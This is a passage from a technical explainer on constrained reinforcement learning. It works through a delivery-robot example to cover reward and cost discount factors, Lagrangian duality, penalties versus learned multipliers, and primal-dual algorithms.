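In the last row, the limit is rescaled so that it again permits fast driving on 40% of steps. The robot uses this allowance in one block at the start and earns 19.95 of a possible 20. Driving slowly from the fiftieth step on barely lowers its return, because rewards that late carry so little weight, but it means slower deliveries for customers who order later in the day.

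Some controllers replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. This makes matters worse if the controller applies the full limit to every new plan. With γ_c = 0.5, every plan starts with three slow steps, so the robot always drives slowly and earns 10, less than the best stationary policy. With γ_c = 0.99 and a limit of 4, every plan starts with fast driving, so the robot never slows down and its cost return is 100, or 25 times the limit. The controller can avoid both outcomes by tracking how much of the limit it has already used.

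### Why one Bellman equation no longer suffices

Many methods for constrained problems weight cost by a multiplier λ and maximise J_R − λJ_C. Wachi and colleagues point out that when reward and cost have the same discount factor, this combination is an ordinary value function. The agent receives r − λc instead of r at every step, and the value function satisfies a single Bellman equation.

With unequal factors, the combination is the expected value of

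Σ_t γ_r^t [ r_t − λ (γ_c/γ_r)^t c_t ].

The weight of a unit of cost relative to reward now depends on the step number. With γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.5, this weight is multiplied by 5/9 at every step. An action that is not worth its cost on the first step can be worth it on the tenth in the same state, so an equation that depends only on the state cannot express this tradeoff.

For λ = 4, the robot gains from driving fast once 4 × (5/9)^t is below 1, which happens from t = 3 onward. Driving fast only from then on gives a combined objective of 17.29 − 4 × 0.25 = 16.29, while a stationary policy has the value 10(1 + p) − 8p, which is at most 12. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that when an objective adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be an ε > 0 such that no stationary policy comes within ε of the best value, even if there are finitely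 many states and actions and the policy can randomise.

A learning algorithm can still train one value estimate with γ_r and another with γ_c, and combine them when it updates the policy. This works for improving stationary policies, but it cannot find the schedules in the last table unless the agent can observe the step number or a proxy for it.

Late harm is also hard to deter when its penalty shrinks over time relative to the reward. With discount factors of 0.9 for reward and 0.5 for harm, λ would have to exceed 1.8^50, or about 6 trillion, for the penalty to outweigh the reward for fast driving at step 50. If the two factors are equal, any λ above 1 deters fast driving at every step.

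### What the optimal policies look like

Feinberg and Shwartz show that adding the step number to the state turns a problem with mixed discount factors into a standard discounted one. The new problem has infinitely many states, since it has a separate copy of each original state for every step, but the copies for distant steps are simple.

This happens because the term with the smaller discount factor becomes negligible relative to the other as t grows. With finitely many actions, the gap between the best action and the next best has a minimum size, and the shrinking term eventually becomes too small to close it. From then on, the agent in effect optimises only the criterion with the larger factor and uses the other to break ties. It ends up maximising reward and ignoring safety if γ_c is below γ_r, or minimising cost and ignoring the task if γ_c is above γ_r and the constraint binds. In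 the table, the robot accordingly finishes with "always fast" at 0.5 and "always slow" at 0.99.

*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, published in 1995, proves a general version of this result. If a feasible policy exists, some optimal policy follows a fixed, deterministic rule from some step onward. Before that step, its choices may depend on the step number and may be random, but randomisation adds at most as many extra actions as there are constraints. The robot has one constraint, and its best policy for γ_c = 0.99 and d = 4 makes one random choice, on the fifth step. The paper also gives a linear programming algorithm for approximate solutions. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* provides an implementable algorithm that computes an optimal policy when one discounted cost is minimised and another, with a different discount factor,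 is limited.

Neither result justifies the survival interpretation. Feinberg and Shwartz report a proof by Shwartz that problems with mixed discount factors cannot, in general, be interpreted in terms of several time scales, so two factors cannot generally be treated as one time scale for the task and another for safety.

The usual theory breaks down when the reward and the cost have different discount factors, but it still holds if they share a factor that varies. In *Constrained Optimality Problem of Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces*, Wu and Tang (2021) study problems in which each state s has its own factor α(s). The weight of a cost at step t is the product of the factors of all the states visited before that step. Because the objective and the constraints use the same weights, a single occupancy measure still determines all of them. Wu and Tang prove that some stationary policy,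 possibly randomised, is optimal under fairly general conditions, which include an upper bound below 1 on the factors.

A discount factor that varies by state is useful for equipment whose chance of surviving depends on where it is. A robot might have a factor of 0.8 in a crowded street and 0.95 in an empty one, and the operator could still look for a stationary policy. For cases where the danger also depends on the action, Wu and Tang point to earlier work that lets the factor vary with both state and action when there are countably many states.

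### Finding good stationary policies

An engineer may still want a stationary policy, because it is easier to store, test and explain than one with a different rule for each step. With equal factors, the linear program finds the best stationary policy quickly. With unequal factors, each policy has one occupancy measure per factor, and the same action probabilities must produce all of these measures. This requirement is not linear, so the linear program no longer applies.

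*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that when the discount factors differ, the problem is NP-hard for stationary policies in general, including randomised ones, whereas with equal factors it is NP-hard only for deterministic policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* states the result for feasibility. With m states and 2m − 1 constraints, all with distinct discount factors, even deciding whether a feasible stationary policy exists is NP-hard.

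The five-node network from the previous section helps explain why. Its randomised policy has the same value as the full cycle at γ = 1/2, but at γ = 0.9 the randomised policy has a value of only 1.22, compared with 2.44 for the full cycle. Constraints at enough different discount factors can exclude every such substitute, so that any feasible stationary policy must be a Hamiltonian cycle.

The theorem applies to problems in which the number of constraints grows with the number of states, so it does not show that a problem with one reward, one cost and two discount factors is equally hard. The situation for learning algorithms was even less clear in 2020. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* lists as an open question whether a common scheme that updates the policy and the Lagrange multipliers at different speeds can work with several discount factors.

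Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, search only for deterministic stationary policies. They reduce the search to a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. One way to write such a program is to give each discount factor its own occupancy measure and add a variable for each state-action pair that is 1 if the policy chooses the action and 0 otherwise. An occupancy measure may put weight only on pairs whose variable is 1. This forces all the measures to describe the same policy and keeps every constraint linear.

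Dolgov and Durfee describe their method as the first computationally feasible algorithm for finding policies of this kind. Mixed integer programs can still take exponential time in the worst case, but mature solvers handle many of them well. The restriction to deterministic stationary policies can substantially reduce the return. For γ_c = 0.5 and a limit of 0.25, the robot's only feasible policy of this type is to always choose slow, which earns 10. A randomised policy earns 11.25, and a schedule earns 17.29.

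A related problem combines a discounted cost with an undiscounted goal. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs* (2021) maximizes the probability of ever reaching a set of target states while keeping the total discounted cost below a threshold. Reaching the target late is worth as much as reaching it early, so the goal in effect has a discount factor of 1. Deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can do this is NP-complete, and this problem too is solved with a mixed integer program.

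### The cost in training and the cost in the results

Much of this difficulty disappears if reward and cost share one discount factor, as they do in some recent papers. *PNAct* (2025), which concerns attacks on safe reinforcement learning, uses a single factor "for convenience and to ensure stationary optimality". *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also defines both returns with one γ, while *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost a separate factor γ_c. Stationary optimality is a sound reason to make the two factors equal, but it does not determine which value they should share, and a value that suits the task may be far too small for safety.

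A second problem is that the limit and the cost return may be on different scales. The theory limits the discounted cost, but Lim and Yoo (2026) observe in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* that many safe reinforcement learning tasks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, which is a run of fixed maximum length. They insist that the limit and the cost return be on the same scale.

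Suppose an episode has T steps and the limit on its plain cost total is d. If the cost is spread evenly, each step carries d/T, and the matching discounted limit is

d_γ = (d/T) (1 − γ_c^T)/(1 − γ_c).

If a task permits 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode, spread evenly, the equivalent limit on discounted cost is about 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 15.8 at 0.999. It approaches 25 as the factor approaches 1. An engineer who applies the limit of 25 directly to the discounted cost at 0.99 allows an evenly spread cost of 250 per episode, ten times the task's limit.

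The formula depends heavily on the assumption that costs are spread evenly over the episode. If a policy incurs all its 25 units in the first 25 steps, its discounted cost at 0.99 is 22.2, so it meets the task's limit but exceeds the converted limit almost ninefold. The opposite error, accepting a policy that breaks the task's limit, is more dangerous. A policy that is safe for 367 steps and unsafe for the remaining 633 has a discounted cost just under 2.5, so it satisfies the converted limit even though its episode cost is 25 times what the task allows.

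Training gives the agent an incentive to find such policies whenever taking risks late yields high reward. An engineer could measure when costs occur and adjust the conversion, but the timing changes as the policy changes, so the engineer would have to repeat the adjustment throughout training.

An algorithm can instead compare the undiscounted total cost of an episode with the limit. Lim and Yoo note that existing implementations commonly use the cost of completed episodes to balance reward against the constraint. Such an algorithm can still use a discounted estimate of future cost, called a cost critic, to decide which actions to change. The final policy then has to satisfy the task's actual limit. But the critic gives late costs too little weight, so the algorithm may remove harmless early risks before damaging late ones, and the policy it finds may not be the best one for that limit.

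Completed episodes are also scarce when thousands of simulations run in parallel and the algorithm updates after only a few steps of each. Lim and Yoo tested ways to address this on navigation tasks with two simulated vehicles, Point and Car, and a cost limit of 25. In their baseline, all simulations started together, and the algorithm reused the last available episode cost until new episodes finished. With 2,000 simulations, the average cost was 55 for Point and 66 for Car.

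They then staggered the simulations so that each batch covered every stage of an episode, and compared two ways of estimating cost. One added up the sampled costs across the stages and checked the sum against the task's limit. The other checked the critic's values against a limit expressed on the critic's scale. Both included a safety margin for sampling error. The table gives the average episode costs for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that restricts each policy update to keep the cost near or below the limit.

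| Parallel simulations | Point, sampled costs | Point, critic | Car, sampled costs | Car, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.9 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 22.2 |
| 4,000 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 18.4 | 25.8 |
| 8,000 | 21.2 | 26.9 | 21.1 | 26.4 |

With sampled costs, the average cost stayed below 25 in all six settings, but with the critic it exceeded 25 in three. The critic's policies earned more reward, for example 20.6 against 18.8 for Point with 8,000 simulations. Lim and Yoo point out that the critic learns from short segments and that the safety margin does not cover its errors. The two methods differ in both the estimator and the scale of the limit, so the experiment cannot show how much of the excess comes from discounting. Still, the results favour checking the limit against costs that the agent actually incurred, in the units the operator used to set it.

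### Limits without discounting

If discounting distorts the limit, the obvious response is to set γ_c = 1, which is straightforward for an episode of known length. The cost return then becomes the expected number of costly steps, late harm counts in full, and the violation bound becomes d.

But if rewards still have a discount factor below 1, the two factors are unequal again. With 100 steps, a limit of 40 fast ones and γ_r = 0.9, the robot does best by driving fast for the first 40 steps. This earns a discounted reward of 19.85, compared with an average of 14 for driving fast with probability 0.4 at each step. To remove the incentive to drive fast early, the operator would have to stop discounting reward as well.

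An undiscounted limit also needs an end point. Over an infinite run, the robot could take at most four fast steps under its limit of 4, and if every available action carried some risk, no policy would be feasible. Values also become harder to calculate, because repeated use of the Bellman equation is guaranteed to converge only for discount factors below 1. An algorithm must instead work backwards from the end of the episode or rely on special features of the problem.

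For systems that run indefinitely, the operator can limit the average cost per step instead. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps becomes 0.025 per step. The policy of nine slow steps followed by fast driving has an average cost of 1, so a limit of 0.4 correctly rules it out.

A limit on average cost ignores the start of a run, just as average reward does. The robot could drive fast for its first million steps and slowly from then on, and its average cost would still be 0. The average also ignores failures that can happen only once. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the total cost of a run is at most 1, so the average approaches 0 as the run gets longer. Every policy then satisfies the limit, including one that is certain to wreck the robot. An average limit is therefore better suited to harms that recur, such as near misses or battery wear, than to one-time harms, which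 call for a limit on the total.

When a limit on average cost is combined with discounted reward, there may also be no optimal policy. Suppose the robot has γ_r = 0.9 and its average cost must not exceed 0.4. If it drives fast for N steps and then slowly for ever, it satisfies the limit and earns 20 − 10 × 0.9^N, which increases with N. Only driving fast for ever earns the full 20, and that exceeds the limit. So for every policy that satisfies the limit, there is another that also satisfies it and earns more. Feinberg and Shwartz report that an optimal policy may likewise not exist for objectives that add a discounted reward to an average one, although there are policies arbitrarily close to the best value.

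They consider it more natural to replace the average with a discounted sum whose factor is close to 1. Optimal policies exist for such a sum, and algorithms can compute them. For the robot, γ_c = 0.999 and a limit of 400 again correspond to fast driving on 40% of steps. But the optimal policy is to drive fast for about 510 steps and slowly from then on. Taking those risks at the start stops being advantageous only if the operator also raises γ_r to 0.999.

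## The Lagrangian and the price of a constraint

The linear program cannot be used for most learning problems because the transition probabilities are unknown. Learning algorithms for ordinary MDPs do not need these probabilities, but they maximise a single reward and cannot take a limit on cost as input. The method of Lagrange multipliers lets these algorithms handle the limit through the reward. It subtracts a price from the reward for each unit of cost and searches for the price at which the limit holds.

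### From a limit to a price

Let λ ≥ 0 be the price per unit of cost return. The Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from the reward return for each unit of cost return above the limit and adds λ for each unit below it. When reward and cost share a discount factor, maximising L at a fixed λ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, because the remaining term λd is the same for every policy.

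The original problem can be recovered from L. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R. If it is infeasible, the opponent can raise λ without end and push L towards minus infinity. So

max_π min_{λ ≥ 0} L(π, λ)

is the highest return of any feasible policy, which is 14 for the delivery robot.

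Now reverse the order, so that λ comes first and the policy responds to it. The best value the agent can reach at a given price is the dual function, D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ). For the robot,

L = 10(1 + p) − λ(10p − 4) = 10 + 4λ + 10p(1 − λ).

If λ is below 1, the robot does best with p = 1, and D(λ) = 20 − 6λ. If λ is above 1, it does best with p = 0, and D(λ) = 10 + 4λ.

| Price λ | Best response | Cost return of that response | D(λ) |
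|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Always fast | 10 | 17 |
| 1 | Any p | 0 to 10 | 14 |
| 1.5 | Always slow | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | Always slow | 0 | 18 |

The lowest value is 14, at λ* = 1, and it equals the constrained optimum.

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. A feasible policy incurs no net penalty, so its L is at least its J_R, and D(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies. For example, computing D(0.5) alone is enough to show that no feasible policy has a return above 17. The duality gap is the smallest value of D(λ) minus the best feasible return, and it is zero for the robot.

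The dual function is also easy to minimise. It is convex because L is a straight line in λ for each policy, and the dual function is the maximum of these lines. It has only as many unknowns as there are constraints, however large the MDP. Its slope at λ is d − J_C for the policy that maximises L at that λ, which is 4 − 10 = −6 on the left of the robot's minimum and 4 − 0 = 4 on the right. Algorithms that learn λ can therefore use the measured cost of the current policy to decide whether to raise or lower λ.

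### What the price measures

The optimal multiplier λ* equals the slope of the frontier of return against cost. For the robot, this slope is 1 at a cost limit of 4. An operator can use λ* to judge whether a limit is worth renegotiating.

In the two-district example, λ* is 3 for a limit of 4. With a limit of exactly 5, any price from 1 to 3 minimises the dual function, because the frontier has a corner there and its slope drops from 3 to 1. If the operator sets a separate limit of 4 for each district, each limit has its own price, so the operator can compare how much reward relaxing each one would add. An extra unit of permitted cost in A lets p_A rise by 0.1 and adds 1.5 to the average extra reward, while the same unit in B adds 0.5, so the prices are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

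A limit that does not bind has a price of zero. With d = 12, the robot's dual function is 20 + 2λ up to λ = 1 and steeper after that, so its minimum is at λ = 0. This is an instance of complementary slackness, the rule that

λ* (d − J_C(π*)) = 0

for an optimal policy π*. Either the cost return equals the limit or the price is zero. A positive λ* therefore tells the operator that the limit is costing some return.

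### When a finite price exists

The usual condition for a well-behaved price is Slater's condition, which requires some policy whose cost return is strictly below the limit. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use it to bound λ*. If a policy π_s stays below the limit by a margin ξ, then

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_s)) / ξ.

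The bound follows from the dual function. At λ*, the Lagrangian of π_s is at least J_R(π_s) + λ*ξ, and with no duality gap it cannot exceed J_R(π*). For the robot, the always-slow policy has a return of 10 and a margin of 4, so λ* is at most (14 − 10)/4 = 1, which is also its exact value. An engineer who does not know the optimal return can use the largest conceivable return, 20, instead, which gives a bound of 2.5. This looser bound still limits an algorithm's search to values of λ between 0 and 2.5.

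The bound grows as the margin shrinks, and without any margin a finite λ* may not exist. Suppose the robot has a speed dial instead of two speeds. At setting x, between 0 and 1, it receives a reward of 1 + √x and incurs a cost of x per step, so the ends of the dial match slow and fast driving. If the limit is 0, the only feasible setting is x = 0, which has a return of 10. But for any λ of at least 1/2, the robot's best setting is x = 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. The dual function over that range is 10 + 2.5/λ, which approaches the optimal return of 10 but never reaches it. There is therefore no duality gap, but no finite λ enforces the limit.

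If no policy is feasible, D(λ) decreases without bound as λ rises. A program that adjusts λ automatically will then keep raising it, which can ruin the training run.

### Why the duality gap is zero

Textbook results on Lagrange multipliers guarantee a zero duality gap for convex problems, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. Suppose a robot has to pass two gates in a row to earn a reward of 1, and turning back at either gate ends the run. Ignoring discounting, a policy that enters each gate with probability q earns q² on average. Always entering earns 1 and never entering earns 0. In a convex maximisation problem, the policy halfway between them would earn at least their average, 1/2, but here it earns 1/4.

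The gap depends on the shape of the frontier. D(λ) is the height, measured at cost d, of the lowest line of slope λ that lies on or above the whole frontier. The best λ makes this line as low as possible at d. If the frontier never gets steeper as the limit grows, some line touches it exactly at d, and the gap is zero. If the frontier has a dent at d, every such line passes above it there, and the gap is the depth of the dent. The frontier of a CMDP has no dents because mixing two policies by a coin toss before each run fills them in.

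For finitely many states and actions, the result is ordinary duality for the linear program over occupancy measures, a formulation that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits to Altman's book. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for continuous states and actions in compact sets, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. The proof generalizes the mixing argument. It averages the occupancy measures of two policies, each optimal for a different limit, and uses the fact that some policy has the averaged measure. That policy achieves the average of the two returns at the average of the two limits, so the frontier is concave.

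The argument still holds when the reward and cost discount factors differ, as long as the operator can choose a policy at random before each run. It can fail for stationary policies, because a single occupancy measure no longer determines both J_R and J_C.

### Restricted policies and uncertain models

The theorem covers the full set of policies, but engineers usually search a smaller one. Suppose the robot can use only its two deterministic stationary policies. The dual function doesn't change, because the best responses in the table were already deterministic, so its minimum is still 14. But the only feasible policy is now "always slow", which has a return of 10, so the duality gap is 4. The frontier is flat at 10 until it jumps to 20 at d = 10. If the robot could set p in steps of 0.25, the best feasible choice would be p = 0.25, with a return of 12.5 and a gap of 1.5.

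A richer set of policies leaves a smaller gap. Paternain and colleagues call a parametrised class of policies ε-universal if it can match any policy's action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. They show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε. The constant matters because small errors accumulate along a trajectory. By their analysis, the occupancy measure can shift by as much as ε/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can move a tenth of the robot's discounted time budget.

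They tested this in a grid world where an agent has to cross a river to reach a goal. The shortest route uses an unsafe bridge, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best response to each value of the Lagrange multiplier exactly, the duality gap nearly vanished. When they replaced that computation with a single approximate learning step, the gap closed more slowly. They then merged neighbouring squares so that the policy had to treat them alike. Coarser merging led to a larger gap, and with the coarsest grid the agent did not learn a successful policy.

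Paternain and colleagues concede that common neural network policies are not ε-universal in this sense. These networks typically output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution over actions. A robot whose speed follows a bell curve cannot drive at full speed 40% of the time and slowly the rest. A large network can make the mean depend on the state in very complicated ways, but the distribution is still a bell curve, so the network's size is not evidence of a small gap.

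The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. Operators who do not know the true transition model may want the limit to hold for every model in a range. The worst model can then differ between policies, and between reward and cost, so averaging occupancy measures no longer works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The duality gap is positive, and it disappears when the two ends of the interval coincide. A method that relies on λ alone may therefore fail when the limit must hold across a range of models.

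### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers

The simplest way to discourage an unwanted event is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever it happens. This is the Lagrangian with λ set by hand. Paternain and colleagues note that, because the duality gap is zero, penalties and limits produce the same trade-offs between reward and cost. The difficulty is finding the penalty that corresponds to a given limit.

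With the speed dial, a limit of 4 corresponds to x = 0.4 and a penalty of 0.79 per unit of cost. If the operator tightens the limit to 1, the right penalty doubles to 1.58. If someone rescales the reward from euros to cents, the penalty has to be a hundred times larger, although nothing about safety has changed. Small errors in the penalty matter even more with the two-speed robot, where a penalty of 0.99 gives a cost return of 10 and a penalty of 1.01 gives 0.

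The right penalty also depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which the designer usually doesn't know before training. A constant penalty works only if harm and revenue have the same discount factor. A learned multiplier avoids most of these problems because the operator sets the limit d in units of the cost, and the algorithm learns the penalty per unit of cost.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to find good penalties by hand. At the video game company Ubisoft, they trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

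| Requirements enforced | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement barely interfered with the task, so the agent satisfied it under every penalty. Avoiding lava did interfere with the task, and penalties that were too low did not change the agent's behaviour, while penalties that were too high kept it from reaching the goal.

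The same kind of agent, with learned multipliers, handled each of five constraints when Roy and colleagues imposed them one at a time. When they imposed all five at once, the agent satisfied them but failed the task completely, because it had settled into harmless behaviour that it could hardly leave without violating a constraint. They solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to satisfy all six constraints, and it learned faster when the multiplier of the success constraint also weighted the main reward. In a larger game world, an agent trained with the same method satisfied four constraints and performed the task after up to 50 million steps.

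These results are strong evidence against grid searches, but they don't compare penalties with multipliers under equal conditions. Each penalty setting had 3 million training steps, while the agents with five requirements had 10 million. The successful agents also had an explicit success requirement, which was itself designed by hand and which none of the penalty runs had. A cleverer search than a grid might also have found good penalties. The multipliers did, however, remove the need to repeat that search each time a requirement changed.

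Roy and colleagues also set their limits on the undiscounted share of recent steps in which each behaviour occurred. They used a discount factor (0.9 in the smaller world) only for the critics that guide policy updates.

Their work also shows what happens when no finite multiplier can enforce a constraint. In one test, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then switched to a feasible requirement after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew throughout the impossible phase, the value estimates diverged, and performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers and the main reward's weight to always sum to 1.

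### Why the right price is not enough

Suppose an engineer knows that λ* is 1, puts the penalty into the reward, and runs a standard algorithm. At λ = 1, every policy of the robot has a Lagrangian of 14, including always fast, which is infeasible, and always slow, which has too low a return. The algorithm may therefore return either of these instead of p = 0.4.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that knowing λ* is enough to solve the constrained problem, and gives a general argument against it. Fixing λ turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem, then at least one policy that maximises L(π, λ*) does not solve it. Whenever the constrained optimum has to randomise, infinitely many policies match its value of L(π,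 λ*).

The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. She should still play each move with equal probability, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit any other mix. The robot is in Alice's position. If it always chooses fast, an opponent can lower L from 14 to 8 by raising λ from 1 to 2. If it always chooses slow, the opponent can reduce L to 10 by lowering λ to 0. If it chooses fast with probability p = 0.4, L is 14 for every λ.

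The optimal policy must therefore maximise L at λ*, be feasible, and satisfy complementary slackness, which for a positive λ* means that its cost return equals the limit d. In a small problem, we can construct such a policy by finding two policies that tie for the maximum of L at λ*, one with a cost return above d and one below, and mixing them so that the average is d. A robot that drives fast throughout 40% of its runs uses such a mixture.

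A fixed penalty of λ* solves the constrained problem when only one policy maximises the Lagrangian L at λ*. With the speed dial and a limit of 4, x = 0.4 is the only maximiser at λ* = 0.79, so a fixed penalty of 0.79 is enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises L at λ*, but the reverse fails if a policy that is infeasible or earns too little ties for the maximum. The paper expects such ties to be common, since constrained problems often require randomisation.

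Their example is a monitoring task with three locations. From the base, the agent has to move to site 1 or site 2, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability is optimal and gives each location a third of the time. If the reward instead puts fixed weights λ_1 and λ_2 on time at the sites and a weight of 1 on time at the base, no values of λ_1 and λ_2 make an optimal policy for the original task the only one that maximizes the reward. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two sites together. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

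### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by letting the multiplier keep changing after training. During training, the agent treats λ as part of its state and learns a good response to every value of λ, not just λ*. Once deployed, the agent updates λ after each short stretch of steps, raising it if the agent is falling behind on a requirement and lowering it if the agent is ahead.

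Suppose the robot's limit is a long-run average of 0.4 fast steps per step, and that after each step we add 0.1 × (cost − 0.4) to λ. A fast step then raises λ by 0.06 and a slow step lowers it by 0.04. The robot drives fast while λ is below 1 and slowly while it is above. Once λ is near 1, the robot switches back and forth, and the increases and decreases in λ balance when 40% of its steps are fast. The resulting trajectory is optimal, even though neither of the two policies is optimal on its own. The multiplier records how far the robot has exceeded its limit so far.

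Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that trajectories produced in this way satisfy the constraints in the long run with probability one. The average reward is below the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size of the multiplier and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss the requirement. For the robot, η is 0.1 and B is 0.6, so the shortfall is at most 0.018 per step out of 1.4. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all constraints by some margin, that B is finite, and that the average over each stretch of steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. It also assumes that the agent has learned the best response to each λ. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

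The guarantee applies to long-run averages, not to a limit on discounted cost. The procedure starts with λ = 0, so the robot drives fast for its first 17 steps before λ passes 1. At a safety discount factor of 0.9, those steps alone have a cost return of 8.3, about twice the limit of 4. Starting at λ = 1 would avoid this, but the operator would have to know λ* in advance.

Other methods put the constraint's history into the state more directly. Sootla and colleagues do this with the remaining budget, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) does it for long-run averages.

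### Can a single reward express a limit?

The problem with fixed weights is relevant to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, constraints are only a convenience, because a good enough reward function could always replace them.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues against this narrow reading, on the grounds that a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions. This is again because every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so none can single out a policy that has to randomise. The argument assumes finitely many states and actions and one discount factor. The post is more favourable to a looser reading of the hypothesis, as advice to study single-reward problems first, because methods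 for them can be reused inside algorithms that adjust λ.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make λ part of the state, and their agent then learns from an ordinary reward. It learns only how to respond to a given λ. The rule that updates λ enforces the limit, and the agent does not learn this rule by maximising reward. A defender of the hypothesis might cite this work to argue that the original state was too small, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues themselves conclude that some simple tasks cannot be specified without constraints.

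A larger state does not help if the limit applies to an expected cost. Suppose the operator prefers any feasible policy to any infeasible one, and among feasible policies prefers the higher return. With a limit of 4, always fast is infeasible, so the operator prefers always slow. Now suppose the robot chooses at random before each run, driving slowly with probability 0.7 and following the policy under comparison with probability 0.3. If that policy is always slow, the return is 10. If it is always fast, the return is 13 and the cost return is 3, which is within the limit, so the operator now prefers always fast. Adding the same 70% of slow runs to both options has reversed the preference. This can't happen if the operator ranks options by the expected value of a single number, even one that depends on the full history of a run, because the slow runs add the same amount to both options.

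The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory fails here. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a discounted sum of a single reward can represent preferences exactly when they satisfy that theory's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one step to the next. The theorem allows the discount factor to vary between transitions. It is compatible with the argument against the narrow reading, since a limit on expected cost does not meet its conditions.

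One argument against having such preferences is that an operator who thinks every near miss equally bad should be able to put a fixed penalty for each one into the reward and drop the limit. On this view, violating independence is a mistake, and it leads to cases like the lottery winner whose best plan is to squander the money. The reply is that the operator often isn't free to replace the limit with a penalty. A regulator or a contract may set a permitted rate of near misses without specifying an equivalent penalty, and the operator then has to find the policy that earns the most within that rate. Roy and colleagues add that even for goals that satisfy all the axioms, a suitable reward function may be too complicated for a person to write down.

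## Learning the policy and the multiplier together

An operator who sets a cost limit rarely knows the matching multiplier λ*. Primal-dual methods learn it during training. They improve the policy at the current value of λ and measure the policy's cost, then raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if below. They are called primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable.

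### The loop

Each round of a typical primal-dual method has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs of its trajectories.
2. Estimate two advantages for each action taken. The reward advantage A_r(s,a) is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following its policy there. The cost advantage A_c(s,a) is the corresponding difference in cost return.
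3. Make actions with a positive A_r − λA_c more likely and the others less likely. This improves the policy for the reward r − λc.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the step size.

If the delivery robot drives fast with probability p, a fast step gives a reward of 2, compared with an average of 1 + p, so its reward advantage is 1 − p. Its cost advantage is also 1 − p. The combined advantage is (1 − p)(1 − λ), so step 3 makes fast driving more likely when λ is below 1 and less likely when λ is above 1. The maximum in step 4 keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for incurring costs.

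Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied this loop to neural network policies. Their algorithm, RCPO, updates the value estimate fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ most slowly. RCPO can also handle limits that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on average motor torque. It uses a discounted penalty as a guide in the value estimate, but updates λ using the measured value of the quantity the operator wants to limit.

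The proof assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted penalty also meets the actual limit. A robot that can always reduce its torque to zero satisfies this condition. Under this assumption, RCPO converges with probability one to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one.

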